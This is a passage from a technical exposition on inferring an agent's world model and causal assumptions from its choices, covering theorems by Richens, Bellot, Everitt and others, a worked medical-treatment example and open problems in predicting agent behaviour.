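$$\left|\hat P_{ss'}(a) - P_{ss'}(a)\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2\,P_{ss'}(a)\,\big(1-P_{ss'}(a)\big)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

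In this construction, a goal with ten tries has depth 21 and one with 100 tries has depth 201. For the door, a failure rate of 0.5 gives error bounds of 0.20 and 0.065 at these depths. An agent with a failure rate of 0.9 would need goals of depth 1,001 to reach the 0.065 bound. Even an agent that usually fails must therefore have an accurate model if its failure rate holds on deep enough goals. When $\delta$ is small and $n$ is large, the error shrinks faster, roughly as $\delta/\sqrt n + 1/n$.

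Beliefs about rare events are harder to infer. If the door opens less than 6.7% of the time, the robot should choose green even at $k = 0$, so with ten tries we can't distinguish a belief that the door opens 5% of the time from a belief that it never opens. With 100 tries, this limit falls to 0.7%. Similarly, in an environment that seldom changes, an agent may choose the same short goals whether it expects rare changes or none.

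Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent's behaviour reveals nothing about the probabilities when its goals end after one step. Such an agent needs to know only which action is most likely to reach the target. If every action has the same chance of success, any choice is optimal, whether that chance is 1% or 99%.

The theorem assumes that the agent chooses deterministically. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to agents that randomise their choices, provided the failure rate is below one half. Without that limit, a robot could toss a coin to choose a light and then pursue the chosen goal perfectly. It would always achieve at least half the best success rate, and we could infer nothing from its first choice.

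Requiring the same failure rate for every goal is also demanding. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that an agent that chooses using only the current state and the goal will, unless it is optimal, exceed any failure rate below 1 on some sufficiently deep goal. The paper therefore checks one transition at a time, using goals whose best success rate depends only on that transition. For a transition with a probability of 0.3 and an agent with a failure rate of 0.1, its bound is 0.083 with ten tries and 0.032 with 100. The procedure takes the true probability as an input and certifies the transition if the agent's choices are consistent with it. An observer can therefore use it to find where an agent is right about a known environment, but not to learn about an unknown one.

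### Recovering a model that is wrong

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their method in random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained each agent on 500 to 10,000 steps of random behaviour, then estimated the transition probabilities from its choices alone. The table gives the average error over ten agents.

| Steps of training | Goals up to depth 10 | Up to depth 50 | Up to depth 600 |
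|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee for any agent. The method still worked well for agents whose average failure rate was low. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) bounds the average error in terms of the average failure rate.

For agents with only 500 steps of training, deeper goals hardly reduced the error, probably because these agents had learned inaccurate models. Each agent built an explicit model from its training data and planned optimally with it, so its switch points revealed that model. The experiment therefore shows that the method can recover an assumed model, even a mistaken one. It doesn't test the paper's more surprising claim, that a capable agent built without an explicit model must still have learned a model.

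Richens and colleagues also describe a version of the theorem for agents whose choices are nearly optimal according to their own model. The same procedure recovers that model with the same error bound. This is close to inverse rational control with known goals, except that the experimenter chooses goals that reveal each probability instead of waiting for informative situations to arise. As in the work of Reddy and colleagues, the method requires the agent to pursue the goals the experimenter sets.

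### A medical system and a second drug

Knowing how an environment behaves is enough to predict an agent's choices when its goals change, but not always when the environment changes. Suppose the state includes two variables, $X$ and $Y$, that tend to occur together. As Richens and colleagues point out, an agent can plan perfectly if it knows how often each combination follows each action, without knowing whether $X$ causes $Y$ or $Y$ causes $X$. If someone then starts to control $X$ directly, the best action may depend on which variable causes the other.

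In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt work out what an observer can still predict about an agent in environments where it was not observed. They describe the agent's assumed model as a structural causal model, which specifies how each variable depends on its causes and on unobserved factors. An intervention fixes one variable and leaves the other dependencies unchanged. The agent picks the decision that is best according to its model.

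They also assume that the agent is grounded, meaning it is right about how likely each outcome is after each decision in its training environment. It may still be wrong about why those outcomes occur. An agent is weakly predictable after a change if at least one decision would be suboptimal under every model consistent with the observations. It is strongly predictable if ruling out such decisions leaves only one.

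In the main example, a medical AI system chooses between two treatments, A and B. In training, 40% of patients had blood pressure at a certain level. The system will now treat patients who also take a second drug, which brings everyone's blood pressure to that level.

| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Success in training, patients at that level | 100% | 50% |
| Success in training, other patients | 33% | 33% |
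| Success in training, all patients | 60% | 40% |
| Lowest possible success with the drug | 40% | 20% |
| Highest possible success with the drug | 100% | 80% |

Treatment A may have worked for patients who reached that blood pressure naturally because they were fitter or differed in other ways, so it may not be the right choice for patients on the drug, even though it looks like the obvious one. The training data don't show how the other 60% would respond if a drug changed their blood pressure, so a treatment could work for all of them, none of them, or any share in between.

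Bellot and colleagues construct two models that match the training data exactly. In the first, A succeeds for 80% of patients on the drug and B for 20%. In the second, A succeeds for 40% and B for 80%. A system with the first model would choose A and one with the second would choose B, although both behaved identically in training.

To rule out a treatment $d^*$, an observer must show that another treatment $d$ would do better even in its own worst case and the best case for $d^*$. If the system has no other information about the patient, and the outcome $Y$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the condition is

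$$P_d(z, Y=1) \;>\; P_{d^*}(z, Y=1) + 1 - P_{d^*}(z),$$

where $z$ is the new blood pressure level and the probabilities come from training. For A against B, the difference between the two sides is $0.4 - 0.8 = -0.4$. For B against A, it is $0.2 - 1 = -0.8$. These are the lowest values that the system's preference for one treatment over the other could take. Since both are negative, the observer can't exclude either treatment.

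The condition depends heavily on how common the new situation was in training. With the same success rates at each level, the observer could exclude B if more than two thirds of the training patients had been at the new level. If the treatments' success rates at that level differed by only ten percentage points, that share would have to exceed 91%.

### Weakening the assumptions

Bellot and colleagues repeat the calculation for an agent that is only roughly right about its training environment, for one that pursues a slightly different goal, and for changes the observer knows less about.

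| Situation | Lowest preference for A over B | Lowest preference for B over A |
|---|---|---|
| The system is right about the training environment | −0.40 | −0.80 |
| Its probabilities may be off by a total of 0.1 | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| It has its own measure of health, which agrees with at least 90% of recorded successes | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| Older patients, 90% at the new level, for unknown reasons | −0.55 | −1.00 |
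| An unspecified change to blood pressure | −1.00 | −1.00 |

The figures in the second row come from trying random sets of probabilities, which can miss the worst case. Moving 0.1 of the probability to where it does the most damage gives −0.6 and −0.9. In the last row, the system learns that something about blood pressure has changed but not what, and the training data then do not constrain its preferences.

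An agent may also fail to notice small differences in value. If it reliably avoids a decision only when another is better by some margin $\lambda$, the difference in the condition must exceed $\lambda$ instead of zero.

Observing an agent that is grounded in several environments narrows the range, and so does outside knowledge about what causes what. For example, if a doctor knew that patients' blood pressure was unrelated to other influences on their recovery, the success rates at the new level would apply to everyone on the drug. A system that also knew this would choose A.

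### Perceived harm and unfairness

The same method applies to an agent's beliefs about how its decisions affect people. On one definition, an agent regards a decision as fair to someone if it thinks the result would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group. Suppose a decision succeeds for 70% of one group. In the agent's model, their success rate could have been anything from 0% to 100% had they belonged to the other group, so the effect of changing group could be anywhere from −70 to +30 percentage points.

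Whatever the data, this range includes zero and is one unit wide. Bellot and colleagues conclude that nobody can establish from behaviour alone that an agent intends to be unfair, or that it is close to fair, in this sense. An observer can still measure whether the decisions lead to different results for different groups.

Behaviour places more limits on how much harm a system can believe its decisions cause. Bellot and colleagues define a decision as harmful to someone who would have done better under an alternative. Suppose treatment A succeeds for 60% of patients and treatment B for 40%. Based on these rates alone, the system could believe that choosing A over B harms nobody, or that it harms as many as 40% of patients. If A succeeded for 20% and B for 90%, the system would have to believe that choosing A harmed at least 70%.

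These figures follow from the definition but not from the paper's formula, which appears to contain a slip. If two treatments both cured everyone, the formula would imply that choosing one over the other harmed every patient.

### Many goals or one environment

Richens and colleagues show that an observer can accurately recover an agent's model, while Bellot and colleagues show that an agent's observed behaviour may not be enough to predict even which of two treatments it would choose. The results are compatible because Richens and colleagues consider new goals in the same environment, whereas Bellot and colleagues consider the same goal in a changed environment.

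In the medical example, giving the system more goals would not help if it could use only the two treatments. Both models agree about everything that can happen in training, so they would lead to the same choices for every goal. But if the system could also prescribe the second drug, the drug's effects would be part of the environment's transition probabilities. The experimenter could then set goals that involved prescribing the drug and infer from the system's choices what it expected to happen.

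The first result also gives a reason to accept the grounding assumption. A poster for *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* lists competence across many goals as one of three conditions under which agents learn world models. The others are adaptation to many changes in the environment and rational preferences over interventions.

Grounding rules out the mistakes that the fitting methods are meant to detect. The diagnostician who overrates the test, for example, is not grounded, so an observer who assumed grounding would start from the wrong probabilities when predicting what this diagnostician would do in another clinic.

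An observer could combine the two approaches by first fitting the agent's assumed probabilities, then using them in place of the true ones to calculate which decisions the agent might make after a change. Any error in the fit would carry over into the predictions, so the observer should repeat the calculation for every set of probabilities that fits the record reasonably well. The range of predictions would then reflect uncertainty about both the agent's beliefs and its causal assumptions.

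### Recovering causal models from limited data

An observer who can change the environment and watch the agent respond can also learn about its causal assumptions. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, describes a theorem by Richens and Everitt about agents that adapt well to a wide range of changes. Suppose treatment A works only for patients with a hidden condition, and treatment B only for those without it. The experimenter varies the share of patients with the condition and tells the agent the share each time. If the agent switches from B to A when the share passes 40%, it must expect $0.4 \times$ A's cure rate to equal $0.6 \times$ B's, where each rate is among the patients that treatment can help. It therefore believes A's cure rate is 1.5 times B's.

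Repeating this with other changes recovers the probabilities and shows which variables cause which, except in rare cases. The theorem requires the agent to do nearly as well as possible after every change in a large family, including changes that hide some of its observations. It also requires that the agent's decision not affect the other variables that determine its score, so it doesn't apply to the forager, whose button presses empty the boxes.

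The proof allows unlimited queries, each of which returns the agent's exact policy. Levine asks, as an open problem, how many experiments an observer would need if each returned only a single action, drawn at random from the policy, and how that number depends on the desired accuracy and on how far the agent falls short of optimal behaviour. Levine suggests starting with two-variable problems, where an observer can calculate exactly which models are consistent with the behaviour.

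The observer could need many observations, because the most informative choices are those where the agent is almost indifferent. An agent that uses softmax choice picks each option about half the time near the switch point. Telling a 52% preference from a 50% one takes about 2,500 choices, even if the observer accepts a margin of only two standard errors.

Levine also asks whether a recovered model should use the researcher's variables or the agent's. The researcher normally chooses them, for example by deciding that a gambler's assumptions concern how often the arms swap, but the agent may represent the world with different ones. If two models make identical predictions, it isn't obvious that their hidden variables must correspond. Levine cites work by Wentworth and Lorell on "natural latents", which gives conditions under which they must, and a related approach by Eisenstat called condensation.

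The choice of variables can affect predictions even for a simple agent. In the casino with payout rates of 60% and 40%, a gambler who assumed a hazard rate of 0.07 would leave after five wins and three losses. The gambler who only counts losses, and whose earlier record suggested the same hazard rate, would leave after the second loss. This is because the counting rule has no variable for swaps or payout rates.
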